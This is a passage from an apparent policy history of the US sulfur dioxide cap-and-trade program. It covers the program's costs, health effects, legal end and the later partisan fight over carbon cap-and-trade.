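Trading's best-supported effect was on the size of the cut in sulfur dioxide emissions. White House policymakers looked for the point at which each further ton would cost much more to remove, and thought it lay at about 7 or 8 million tons. Trading would raise that point, although nobody knew by how much. Chan and colleagues conclude that without trading, the Bush administration would probably not have endorsed a cut of 10 million tons, and Congress would probably not have passed one.

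This judgment is counterfactual and comes partly from people who helped design the program, but the cost estimates make it plausible. Bush told Mitchell that the whole clean air bill could cost no more than $20 billion a year, give or take $1 billion. ICF's estimates for the EPA implied that even limited trading would save about $3 billion a year. Without those savings, negotiators would have had to weaken other parts of the bill or accept a smaller cut in SO2 to stay within Bush's limit.

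The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original argument. Emissions trading probably made the cut larger, but Congress might have passed a smaller one without it.

Earlier bills had failed even though some would have lowered costs by letting states decide which plants made the cuts. Keohane and colleagues explain that legislators usually care more about who pays than about the total cost. A president has more reason to worry about the national cost, so it makes sense that the clearest signs that lower costs mattered are in the White House.

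#### Paying off the losers

Chan and colleagues think free allowances were critical to gaining the support, or at least the acquiescence, of Midwestern power companies and their representatives. Making utilities buy an allowance for every ton they still emitted would have roughly doubled the program's cost. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) also say utilities and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed an auction.

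Utilities do not pay for their remaining emissions under command-and-control regulation, so free allowances mostly just kept trading from being more expensive for them than command-and-control would have been. The allowances also gave Congress something valuable to hand out without raising the Phase II cap.

The dirty plants' share of Phase II allowances shrank as legislators adjusted the rules, and cleaner units got more than the basic rule would have given them. If Congress had mainly used these allowances to compensate the losers, the dirty plants' share should have grown. The Phase I allowances for Ohio, Indiana and Illinois and the bonuses for scrubbers look more like compensation. Overall, though, Congress used the allowances more to reward members of the majority than to win over opponents.

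#### Giving a party a reason to say yes

Trading clearly helped President Bush. He had promised to cut SO2 before he had a plan, and trading let him keep that promise in a way that suited his party, which favored deregulation. It also helped some Democrats, who could point to Project 88 and EDF if anyone accused them of giving in to polluters.

There is much less evidence about ordinary Republican members of Congress. They also voted for conventional rules in the same bill, and environmental votes usually had support from both parties at the time. They may have cared more that their president had proposed the bill than about how it controlled sulfur. The later Republican turn against cap-and-trade suggests that a market design's appeal to the party depends on who proposes it and for what purpose.

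#### Changing beliefs

Researchers use the term "solution aversion" for people's tendency to doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the proposed remedy. If solution aversion was behind the opposition to acid rain bills, emissions trading might have made opponents more willing to believe that acid rain was serious. There is no direct evidence that it did. The dispute over the damage continued until the vote, and legislators could support the bill for regional or electoral reasons without changing their minds about the damage to lakes.

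Kelman's survey cannot settle whether the market instrument won over opponents in 1990, because it measured opinions about pollution charges, not pollution itself. A repeat that year could have shown whether staff had become more supportive of markets. In his Grist article, Stavins guessed that a repeat would find more support among Republicans and much more among Democrats, but too little improvement in understanding to explain the change.

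## 1992 to 2026: what the sulfur market achieved and how it ended

Utilities began trading allowances in 1992, three years before they needed any. In the first deal, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, bought 10,000 allowances from Wisconsin Power and Light. Schmalensee and Stavins show that prices stayed low and stable for the program's first decade. Around 2002 an allowance cost $150 to $200, compared with the $500 to $1,000 utility executives had expected.

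Phase I's fairly loose limits alone cannot explain the low allowance prices of the 1990s. Owners could save allowances for Phase II, so anyone who expected a high price in 2000 had a reason to buy in 1995, which would have raised the price right away. Utilities had evidently found cutting sulfur cheaper than they had feared.

### Early cuts and full compliance

In 1995 the law allowed the plants in the program 8.7 million tons of SO2, but they emitted only 5.3 million (Burtraw and Swift, 1996, *A New Standard of Performance*). The allowed total included bonus allowances and those of extra units that owners had volunteered for Phase I. Ellerman (2003) calculated in *Are cap-and-trade programs more environmentally effective than conventional regulation?* that plants cut emissions by twice as much as the cap required over Phase I. They banked the unused allowances and used them in Phase II,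 so power plants could legally emit 10.6 million tons in 2001, above the permanent cap of 8.95 million. Banking did not change the total tons the law allowed, but it gave the lakes some relief sooner.

Power plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a drop of 36 percent, while electricity generation from coal grew by 25 percent. Emissions fell below the permanent cap in 2007 and reached 5.1 million tons in 2010, though by then utilities were also preparing for stricter rules.

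Compliance was almost perfect. Plants emitted over 10 million tons a year, yet they lacked allowances for only 54 of those tons in 2000 and for 11 the year after. Ellerman argues that it was more unusual that nobody got an exemption. Under a uniform rule, owners with high costs ask the regulator for relief, but owners with low costs never ask for a stricter limit, so the rule tends to loosen over time. Under the Acid Rain Program, an owner with high costs could buy allowances, which was cheaper than petitioning the EPA. Congress had also written the allocation itself, which left little to sue the agency about. The most significant lawsuit concerned the volunteered units, where the EPA had some discretion.

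Most Phase I units switched to cleaner coal, as these figures from Schmalensee and Stavins show:

| Main method | Share of units | Share of emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to or blending in low-sulfur coal | 52% | 59% |
| Low-sulfur coal plus extra allowances | 32% | 9% |
| Scrubbers | 10% | 28% |
| Closing the unit | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 3% | 2% |

### Cheap coal and the railroads

The cleanest coal in the country, and the cheapest to mine, comes from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. Most coal plants are along or east of the Mississippi, so the cost of using this coal depends heavily on freight. Until 1976 a federal commission set railroad rates. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers, and the average cost of hauling Powder River coal to Midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

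The effect on a plant's choices shows up in data from Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*. (Their lead author, H. Ron Chan, is not the Gabriel Chan who wrote about the Harvard workshop on the 1990 law.) Their averages give roughly these costs for an older Midwestern plant in 2002, in 1995 cents per million Btu and with allowances at $160:

| Choice | Coal | Equipment | Allowances | Total |
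|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-sulfur Appalachian coal | 116 | 0 | 46 | 162 |
| The same coal with a scrubber | 116 | 101 | 7 | 224 |
| Powder River coal | 97 | 48 | 6 | 151 |

The equipment cost for Powder River coal covers adapting a boiler built for a different kind of coal. If allowances cost nothing, the plant would burn Appalachian coal at 116 cents rather than cleaner coal at 145. Switching saves money once allowances cost more than about $118. If freight had cost 15 cents more, the plant would have kept its old coal and bought allowances. This average plant needed both cheap freight and a price on sulfur to make switching worthwhile.

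Boilers that were easier to convert could switch profitably without an acid rain law. Emissions at the plants the program later covered were already falling from 1985 to 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate by Denny Ellerman and coauthors that railroad deregulation accounted for about a third of the reductions in the program's early years and the program accounted for the rest.

The program may also have helped make low-sulfur coal cheaper. Burtraw and Swift argue that the prospect of higher sales led railroads to invest and compete. Between 1990 and 1994, use of this coal grew by 28 percent while its price fell by 9 percent. Some of that might have happened without the program, so its contribution is hard to separate from the railroads'.

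### How much the market saved

In 1990 the EPA forecast that the program would cost $6.1 billion a year by 2010. Two estimates from 1998 put the figure at $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion, according to Chan and colleagues in their account of the workshop. The difference is mostly because the agency overestimated the cost of cutting sulfur. People sometimes treat it as the savings from trading, but the EPA had already assumed in its forecast that utilities would trade.

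Economists estimate what the market saved by comparing what plants spent under the program with what they would have spent under some other rule, usually one with the same total emissions. Because that rule never existed, they have to model what each plant would have done under it. The estimate depends on which rule they choose, which years they study and how they model the plants' options.

Two of the best-known studies came out in 2000, one by Curtis Carlson and coauthors and the other by Ellerman and coauthors. Both compared trading with a uniform performance standard, which sets the same maximum emission rate for every plant. Chan, Chupp and colleagues used the same kind of alternative and summarized the earlier results. All the figures are in 1995 dollars:

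| Study | Period | Annual savings from trading |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson and coauthors | Phase I, potential | $250 million |
| Carlson and coauthors | 1995 and 1996, actual | slightly below zero |
| Carlson and coauthors | Phase II, forecast | $784 million |
| Ellerman and coauthors | Phase I | $360 million |
| Ellerman and coauthors | Phase II, forecast | $1.92 billion |
| Chan, Chupp and colleagues | 2002 | about $200 million |

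Carlson and coauthors estimated plants' costs from 1985 to 1994 data and found that trading could save a lot of money but did not at first. Actual costs were 51 percent above the lowest possible cost in 1995 and 59 percent above in 1996. Utilities were still learning how to use the market, the law was paying some of them to install scrubbers, and some did not know whether state regulators would let them charge customers for allowances.

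Chan, Chupp and colleagues studied 761 older coal-fired units in 2002, when the program was fully running. For each unit, they modeled a choice among 36 ways of buying coal, with or without a scrubber. They then compared the market with a uniform standard that kept total emissions the same. The market's savings came mainly from about 200 high-emitting units that would have had to clean up under the standard.

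They consider $200 million a lower bound. Their model leaves out the benefits of banking, and the matching standard was fairly loose because these units emitted 40 percent more than their allowances for the year. Some owners also wasted money on scrubbers. They had installed them at fourteen of the units since 1995, at a cost of $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160.

Chan and colleagues reported savings of 15 to 90 percent, citing the two studies from 2000, work by Nathaniel Keohane (2003) and others. The range is so wide mainly because the studies assumed different alternatives and covered different parts of the program. Burtraw and Swift compared estimates of the annual cost of four policies:

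- Requiring scrubbers would have cost $7 billion.
- Limiting each plant's emission rate would have cost $4.3 billion.
- A cap with the limited trading of the early years would cost $2.5 billion.
- A cap with more active trading would cost $1.4 billion.

With limited trading, the cap saves 64 percent compared with the scrubber requirement but only 42 percent compared with the rate limits. With active trading, it saves 80 and 67 percent, respectively. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate much smaller savings, about 17 percent of the cost of their uniform standard. Figures of 80 or 90 percent probably come from comparing the market with a particularly expensive rule.

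Burtraw and Swift also found that utilities had saved money mostly without trading with one another. Many used cleaner coal or moved allowances among their own plants. Others saved on scrubbers by leaving out the spare unit, which the old rules had usually led them to include to keep emissions low if another unit broke down. Under the cap, they could use a few allowances during repairs instead. A law that gave each company a fixed total and let it choose how to meet it, but did not allow trading between companies, would have produced much of this saving.

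### Benefits to health

Schmalensee and Stavins put the program's annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, in 2000 dollars. The benefits break down as follows:

| Benefit | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Clearer views in recreation areas | 2–3 |
| Clearer views in residential areas | 2–3 |
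| Lakes, forests and other ecosystems | 0.5 |

They say that health accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, although the figure in their own table is about 90 percent. The lakes and forests that Congress had set out to protect account for less than 1 percent, partly because acidified ecosystems take a long time to recover and partly because it is hard to put a price on a lake.

The deaths come from fine particles that form when SO2 reacts in the air and that people breathe deep into their lungs. A study published in 1990 estimated that the program's benefits would roughly equal its costs, because the strongest evidence on fine particles came later. But Congress had heard of the danger, and George Mitchell cited a figure of up to 50,000 deaths a year in the Senate on the day of its final vote.

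These totals depend heavily on the assumed value of a life and the assumed deadliness of the particles. Chan, Chupp and colleagues valued the harm from the program's remaining emissions in 2002 at $120 billion, assuming $6 million for each death. The figure fell to $46 billion at $2 million per death, and rose to $190 billion with a different estimate of how particles affect death rates. The benefits of cutting emissions are just as sensitive to these assumptions, but they would exceed the program's costs even at a small fraction of the usual estimate.

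*Long Run Effects of Pollution*, by Barreca, Neidell and Sanders, provides more direct evidence. It compares counties around the plants that had to cut emissions in 1995 with counties farther away. Adult deaths in the nearer counties fell by 2.5 to 3.8 percent relative to the others, and deaths from heart and circulatory disease fell most.

All of these benefits come from having less SO2 in the air. A scrubber requirement that removed the same tons at the same plants would have saved the same number of lives at a higher cost.

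### Whether trading moved pollution toward people

Trading can affect health by changing where the remaining pollution comes from. Chan, Chupp and colleagues tested this in two ways with a model that tracks each plant's SO2 through the air to the people who breathe it.

They first compared the market with the uniform standard for the same 761 older units. The market did slightly better, with $170 million less harm and 25 fewer deaths in 2002. Both policies left most of the pollution in heavily populated areas.

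The second comparison covered every plant in the program. It compared actual emissions with those that would have occurred if each plant had emitted only as much as its own allowances permitted, including any banked ones it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons either way, so only their location differed. With trading, the harm was $2.1 billion (1.8 percent) higher, and there were 386 more deaths. With a different estimate of the danger of fine particles, there were 638 more deaths.

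The additional harm occurred because many allowances moved from west to east. Plants near the Powder River Basin could get clean coal cheaply and had allowances to sell. Plants farther east paid more for clean coal, so they bought allowances and emitted more, upwind of large cities. In central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland, trading increased the harm by 5 to 10 percent.

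The authors warn against subtracting the $200 million in savings from the $2.1 billion in harm and concluding that trading did more damage than good. The savings cover only the 761 older units, while the harm covers every plant. The two estimates also compare trading with different alternatives. Compared with a uniform standard, trading saved money and did not harm health overall. It looks harmful only when compared with every plant staying within its own allocation.

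The allocation of allowances was partly responsible. Coal units that already had to meet the stricter limits for new plants received about 2.7 million allowances for 2002 but emitted only 2.3 million tons. The no-trade comparison assumes that every plant would have used all its allowances, but state limits would have prevented some from doing so. Owners could sell their surplus, and many of the buyers were older, dirtier plants in the East. Requiring plants near large populations to use more allowances per ton would have reduced this problem.

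Ellerman had concluded in 2003 that the feared hot spots did not appear. He found that eight states in and around the Midwest had made about 80 percent of the national reduction, because scrubbers cost less per ton at large plants that burn a lot of high-sulfur coal. The later findings are compatible with his because they use a different baseline. Ellerman compared emissions with what they would have been without the program, and by that measure the dirtiest region clearly improved. Chan, Chupp and colleagues compared emissions with the allocation and found that, because of trading, parts of the East improved less than the allocation alone would have required.

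### A critic of the market and a reply

The harshest criticism came from Curtis Moore, Republican counsel to the Senate's environment committee from 1978 to 1989. Moore explains in *Marketing Failure* that he began his research in 2002, when President George W. Bush was preparing to replace parts of the Clean Air Act with more trading. His main article on acid rain, *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (2004), appeared in the Environmental Law Reporter. Ellerman had already answered an earlier version of the argument in 2003.

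Moore pointed out that 41 percent of Adirondack lakes were still acidic and that visibility in the national parks had not improved in the 1990s. A scientist had told the Senate in 1982 that the worst-affected areas might need 75 percent less acid. Moore calculated that this meant cutting emissions in the East to about 4 million tons, less than half the cap Congress chose. Ellerman did not address this in his reply, because he judged the program only by whether it met its emissions target. But Moore was objecting to the size of the cap, not to trading. A command-and-control law with the same target would have left the lakes just as acidic, and without trading Congress would probably have required a smaller cut.

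Moore also wrote that trading was killing people. He relied on a report by the consulting firm Abt Associates, which found that 252 of 600 power plants had increased their SO2 emissions. The report linked 4,800 to 5,600 deaths in 2001 to 41 plants that had increased their emissions or barely cut them. But that figure covers all the pollution from those plants, most of which they would have emitted even without trading. The estimate of 386 deaths is a better measure of trading's effect, although it is for a different year and compares the market with a hypothetical allocation.

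Moore argued that the program was cheap because it did not require much. He objected to comparing actual costs with the consulting firm ICF's high forecasts from 1990. In 1987, ICF had studied a similar bill and predicted costs of $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion for 1995, or about $190 to $430 per ton. The actual cost was about $730 million for 3.9 million tons, or $188 per ton, although Moore's table gives $284. The 1987 forecast was reasonably good on either figure, which weakens the claim that nobody expected the program to be so cheap. The forecast's accuracy does not show that trading saved nothing, because the 1987 bill also allowed some trading within utility holding companies.

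Moore's argument about technology is stronger. Some plants turn coal into gas and remove the sulfur before burning it, which also reduces other pollutants. Only two American power plants were using this method to generate electricity for sale, and both had federal subsidies. The sulfur market gave owners credit only for cutting SO2, so it mostly encouraged cheaper ways to deliver and burn clean coal. Congress had also set aside 300,000 allowances to reward conservation and renewable energy, but by November 2002 utilities had received only 47,493 of them. Schmalensee and Stavins cite evidence that the program did improve scrubbers and plant operations, which is the kind of innovation one would expect when only sulfur has a price.

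### A cap the EPA could not change

By the late 1990s it was clear that power plants should cut SO2 further. Fine particles were more dangerous than most people had thought, and allowance prices showed that another ton would be cheap to remove. But Congress had written the cap into the law and given the EPA no power to tighten it.

In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have lowered the cap, but it failed in a Senate committee in March 2005. Two months later the EPA tried to get a similar result without Congress through its Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut SO2 emissions in the eastern states to 70 percent below the 2003 level. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that plants in the affected states would have to surrender three allowances for each ton they emitted, instead of one.

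Because owners could save their existing allowances for the new program, prices rose before it began. The average price in the EPA's annual auction went from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and later that year the market price passed $1,200. Fuel supply problems also contributed. Track failures in May 2005 disrupted deliveries of Powder River coal, and by December low-sulfur coal cost three times as much in the Midwest as a year earlier. Some utilities went back to high-sulfur coal and needed more allowances. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also reduced natural gas production. Because the supply of allowances was fixed and their price had no upper limit, these shocks raised prices directly.

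The price then fell almost as quickly as it had risen. The EPA announced that it would re-examine the rule, and in June 2006 North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The states cited a part of the Clean Air Act requiring each state to stop emissions that prevent another from meeting air quality standards. Under unlimited trading, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from a distant state and keep polluting North Carolina's air.

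On July 11, 2008, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed and struck down the whole rule. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stay in force while the EPA wrote a new one, but unlimited trading between states clearly had no future under that part of the law. Allowances sold for $70 at the 2009 auction.

The market was vulnerable partly because Congress had written the cap and the allocation of allowances into the 1990 statute. This protected the program by leaving opponents little to challenge in court, but it also left the EPA unable to adjust it. When the agency needed a lower cap, it had to rely on an older part of the law about each state's effect on its neighbors, and a national market could not guarantee that each state would limit the pollution reaching its neighbors.

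The Obama administration finished the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. It gave each state its own limit and allowed trading within states and, to a limited extent, within two groups of states. Plants could not use the old national allowances to meet these limits, so hardly anyone needed them. At the 2012 auction, an allowance for immediate use sold for 56 cents, and one that could not be used for seven years sold for 12 cents. The allowances that utilities had banked by cutting emissions early had lost almost all their value.

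The Supreme Court upheld the replacement rule in 2014, and it took effect the next year. Separate limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, which did not allow trading, pushed utilities further toward installing scrubbers or closing coal plants. By 2023 power plants were emitting well under a million tons of SO2 a year, far below both the 1990 cap and the 4-million-ton limit that Moore thought the eastern lakes needed.

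The Acid Rain Program continues, although its market has ended. Plants must still monitor their emissions and hold an allowance for each ton, but the national cap no longer limits how much they emit. The EPA's page *Reducing power sector emissions under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, updated in December 2025, credits the program with leading to the agency's later trading rules for pollution that crosses state lines.

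## 2003 to 2026: how cap-and-trade lost Republican support

On October 30, 2003, the Senate voted on a cap-and-trade plan for carbon dioxide (CO2), the main gas behind global warming. The sulfur market was then in its ninth year and working well. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, was one of the plan's two sponsors. The plan had the same basic design as the Acid Rain Program, so the vote was a fair test of Republican senators' support for the market approach. Six Republicans voted for the plan and 45 voted against it.

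### Carbon bills from 2003 to 2010

The McCain-Lieberman plan lost in the Senate by 43 to 55. Democrats supported it by 36 to 10, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). Republican support was 12 percent, compared with 87 percent for the 1990 amendments. President George W. Bush opposed the plan, although he was then asking Congress for a tighter sulfur cap with more trading. McCain was optimistic, and said "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

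McCain and his cosponsor, the Connecticut Democrat Joe Lieberman, tried again in 2005 and got only 38 votes. All seven Republicans who had joined the Senate since the first vote voted no. That June the Senate also voted 53 to 44 against killing a nonbinding resolution on enacting mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. Limits in general had broader support than McCain's bill, since at least 15 senators who voted to keep the resolution alive had not voted for the bill.

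Some Republicans had favored carbon trading for years. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that George H. W. Bush's administration promoted it abroad. The European Union resisted the idea at first but adopted a large CO2 market in 2003. In 2007 all three leading candidates for president, McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, supported a cap-and-trade system for the whole American economy.

In 2007, environmental groups and business executives launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which published a detailed plan for a carbon market in January 2009. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist who has also studied the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, describes herself as sympathetic to environmentalism. USCAP was in effect relying on the political formula that people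 credited for the 1990 law. Its members expected a market-based plan to attract Republicans, whose votes they needed because many Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. Businesses in the partnership were supposed to deliver those votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013).

In June 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill after its sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It won the votes of 83 percent of Democrats but only eight Republicans, or 4 percent. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have failed by 211 to 220.

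The Senate never voted on a companion bill. Its Democratic leader, Harry Reid, needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and several attempts at a compromise failed. By the time Reid gave up in July 2010, every Republican senator, including McCain, refused to support any version of cap-and-trade.

Some states set up carbon markets without Congress. *Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) describes working markets in California and a group of northeastern states. The federal government has since turned against such programs. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws she considered illegal, and the order cited California's cap-and-trade program as an example of state overreach.

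### "Cap-and-tax"

Conservative Republicans and some Democrats from coal states attacked the 2009 bill as "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins think President Obama may have helped them by proposing, in his first budget message, to auction all the carbon allowances. Congress had given utilities nearly all the SO2 allowances for free. The Harvard Gazette's *Spoiled opportunity* describes the auction as the key difference between the two plans and the reason Republicans could fight the later one as a tax.

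The slogan fairly described a full auction. In the earlier two-plant example, a plant that buys its allowances from the government at $300 each pays the same as it would under a tax of $300 a ton.

But Waxman and Markey's House bill gave away most of the allowances in the early years, much as Congress had done in 1990, and opponents still used the slogan. The auction in Obama's budget also cannot explain the Republican votes of 2003 and 2005, which came years earlier. It probably gave opponents a better argument but created little of the opposition.

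Free allowances were also less useful for winning over the public than in 1990. At that time, state regulators based electricity rates on utilities' costs, so people assumed that customers would benefit from any free allowances. By 2009 many states let the market set the price of power. A generator in such a market will raise its price even if its allowances are free, because it could have sold each one it uses. Customers would pay more, and the generator would keep the gain.

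Stavins complained that opponents had attacked the method instead of debating the danger of climate change or the cost of the bill. He and Schmalensee call cap-and-trade "collateral damage" in a larger fight over climate policy. The complaint is reasonable, although the left had also attacked the method in 1989, as "a license to pollute". VoxEU makes the same comparison. Stavins did not think an openly declared tax would do any better, because "it's a lot easier to demonize a tax as a tax".

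The sulfur market's record did not protect cap-and-trade from Republican attacks. In December 2010, five months after the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade for carbon, the EPA published a report celebrating the Acid Rain Program's success. Mother Jones noted that Republicans had spent the previous few years attacking the same idea.

### Much higher stakes

A carbon cap places a far greater burden on the economy than a sulfur cap. The United States emitted more than 5 billion tons of CO2 in 2009. At $15 each, 5 billion allowances would have been worth $75 billion a year, 15 times what people in 1990 had expected the SO2 allowances to be worth. The sulfur program covered power plants, while the House bill would also have affected the prices of gasoline and factory goods.

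Carbon was also harder to cut than sulfur. A utility could remove most of its sulfur with a scrubber or buy low-sulfur coal from Wyoming. But all coal is mostly carbon, and power plants had no cheap equipment for removing CO2. Their main choices were to burn less coal or buy allowances, which alarmed states that mined coal or relied on it for electricity.

These costs explain much of the Democratic opposition. Skocpol thinks the bill's failure in the Senate was in one respect unsurprising, given the 60-vote requirement and the regional divisions among Democrats. Her comparison with health care supports this, since Congress passed Obama's health reform despite the same recession and the same hostile Republican leaders. Republican opposition was enough to stop the carbon bill only because Democrats were divided too.

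Higher stakes do less to explain why Republicans were nearly unanimous in opposing a carbon cap. If members of Congress had still been voting mainly by region, as they did on acid rain, Republicans from places with little coal should have supported the cap. But Scott Brown, a Republican who won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010, received a score of zero from the League of Conservation Voters for that year, even though the state's members of Congress had nearly perfect environmental records. One senator is weak evidence, but Republican senators from New England had been among the leading supporters of acid rain controls.

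### When the parties moved apart

The League's scores also help to date the change. Skocpol uses them to measure the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress on environmental votes:

| Year | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

More than three-quarters of the increase after 1990 came in the first ten years. The League chooses which votes to count and favors contested ones, so the exact figures matter less than the timing. Most of the split between the parties came during the decade when the sulfur market started and did better than almost anyone had predicted, before the McCain-Lieberman votes, the "cap-and-tax" slogan and the Tea Party.

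Schmalensee and Stavins see the loss of Republican support for cap-and-trade as part of a general polarization that affected nearly every issue. They list several possible causes. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do tend to have the strongest views. Redistricting has created more safe seats, and people increasingly live near others who think like them. Incumbents raise more than ten times as much money as their challengers, so many face a serious threat only in a primary. The recession that began in 2007 probably made the polarization worse.

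This explains why moderates became rare in both parties, but not why Republicans turned against a method that their own presidents had favored. A polarized Republican Party could have insisted on market-based regulation and rejected every other kind. Redistricting also does not directly affect the Senate, where Republican opposition was complete.

Skocpol argues that Republicans moved right on the environment in the 1990s, well ahead of their voters, and that conservative organizations then brought the voters along. She cites a count by three social scientists, who found that 130 of the 141 English-language books skeptical of environmental problems published from 1972 to 2005 had a link to a conservative think tank. The number of such books rose sharply after 1990. Skocpol treats them as a sign of a larger effort to make the science look unsettled, but does not claim that they changed legislators'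 votes.

The sociologist Robert Brulle estimates that opponents of climate policy spent less than environmental groups did. The opponents spent their money on politics and culture, while environmental groups spent most of theirs on developing solutions.

#### Fox News in 2007 and the Tea Party

Republican voters could still have come to support cap-and-trade in the mid-2000s. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but their concern was rising too. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, had made a popular film about global warming, and a United Nations panel had just called the warming unequivocal.

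Fox News, the main conservative television network, then changed its coverage. The political scientist Frederick Mayer read transcripts from February 2007 and found that Fox reported the panel's findings straightforwardly in one segment on February 2, but that from that evening on its programs mostly presented the science as a hoax or as left-wing politics. Fox ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Doubts about global warming rose sharply afterward, mostly among Republicans.

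Skocpol acknowledges that it is usually hard to know whether a network changes its viewers' opinions or follows them, but she thinks the sudden change points to a deliberate decision. The change came too late to explain why 45 Republican senators voted no in 2003. Fox may have helped keep Republican politicians in their existing position by removing any pressure from their voters to change it.

Polling data fit this view. Brulle and two colleagues combined many surveys into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change, starting in 2002. Politicians' words and actions had the largest effect on the index. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and it rose when Democrats talked about the threat. The economy had a modest effect, while extreme weather and science news had no significant effect.

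The Tea Party made compromise dangerous for individual Republicans. Its supporters protested at the meetings of House Democrats who had voted for Waxman-Markey, and its voters and donors backed challengers to moderate Republicans in the 2010 primaries. McCain faced such a challenge from the radio host J. D. Hayworth. Schmalensee and Stavins describe McCain as a moderate in 2008 who became a solid conservative by 2010 to survive that challenge. Skocpol dates his change to 2007, when his scores from the League of Conservation Voters fell below those of his party's leaders. But the League counts missed votes as votes against the environment, and McCain missed many while running for president, so the later date seems more likely.

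In both accounts, the design of the policy plays only a small part. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* more bluntly traces the defeat to the radicalization of the conservative movement, not to details of science or policy. The two accounts differ more about what reformers should do. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that the attack on cap-and-trade will make future environmental laws needlessly expensive. Skocpol thinks reformers relied too much on negotiations among insiders and needed a popular movement that could put pressure on Congress.

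#### The credit for 1990

Republicans may also have concluded from the 1990 law that environmentalists would never reward them. They had some reason to think so, since many environmental groups had called Bush's bill weak, and he lost the next election.

Little evidence supports this explanation of the reversal. George W. Bush kept proposing emissions trading, and McCain supported it when he ran for president in 2008, so the lesson can't have been very widely learned. The clearest evidence of Republicans thinking about credit concerns Obama. According to Skocpol, the party's leaders in Congress calculated in 2009 that they would get no credit for cooperating if things went well, but might win seats if they refused and the economy stayed weak. That reasoning applied to anything Obama proposed, whatever its design.

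#### Whether the market design helped at all

The carbon bills are evidence against the claim that a market design protects a policy from partisan attack. Republicans rejected cap-and-trade by large margins when one of their own senators sponsored it, and almost unanimously when Democrats did. Opponents also easily relabeled the market a tax.

A command-and-control bill for carbon might have done even worse, but Congress never voted on one of similar size, so there is no direct comparison. Some of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey might have rejected conventional rules, and the bill would not have passed the House without them. Cap-and-trade may therefore have won a few votes that mattered, but it did not stop the issue from dividing the parties.

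### Experiments on remedies and beliefs

The politicians who doubted climate science were largely the same ones who disliked climate policy. One reason might be solution aversion, meaning that some of them doubted the science because they disliked the policy.

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested the idea and named it. They ran four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime. In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a remedy. The remedy was either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or the free market, for example through new green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures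 would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

Solution aversion is not confined to conservatives. In the crime study, participants read about violent break-ins and a proposed remedy, which was either looser or tighter gun laws. Those who favored gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws.

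These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188 participants, half of them Republicans, then about 47 Republicans read each version, and the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. With 120 participants, the margin would be about 23 points. On these figures, the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

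The experiment also supports cap-and-trade less than it seems to. Economists regard a carbon tax as a market-based instrument, but Campbell and Kay grouped it with regulation, and Republicans reacted badly to that category. The "free market" remedy they preferred was new technology, which does not require the government to limit or price anything. Cap-and-trade falls between the two because its market depends on a government-enforced limit. The cap-and-tax slogan was an attempt to move it into the category Republicans disliked.

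#### "Tax" and "offset"

The word alone can make a large difference. In an online experiment that psychologists published in 2010, 245 Americans chose between pairs of identical products, one of which cost a little more because it included a charge for its carbon emissions. A flight from New York to Los Angeles, for instance, cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. Half the participants read that the charge was a carbon tax and half that it was a carbon offset. In both cases the money would go to reducing CO2. The table shows how often they chose the more expensive product:

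| Party | "Offset" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% |

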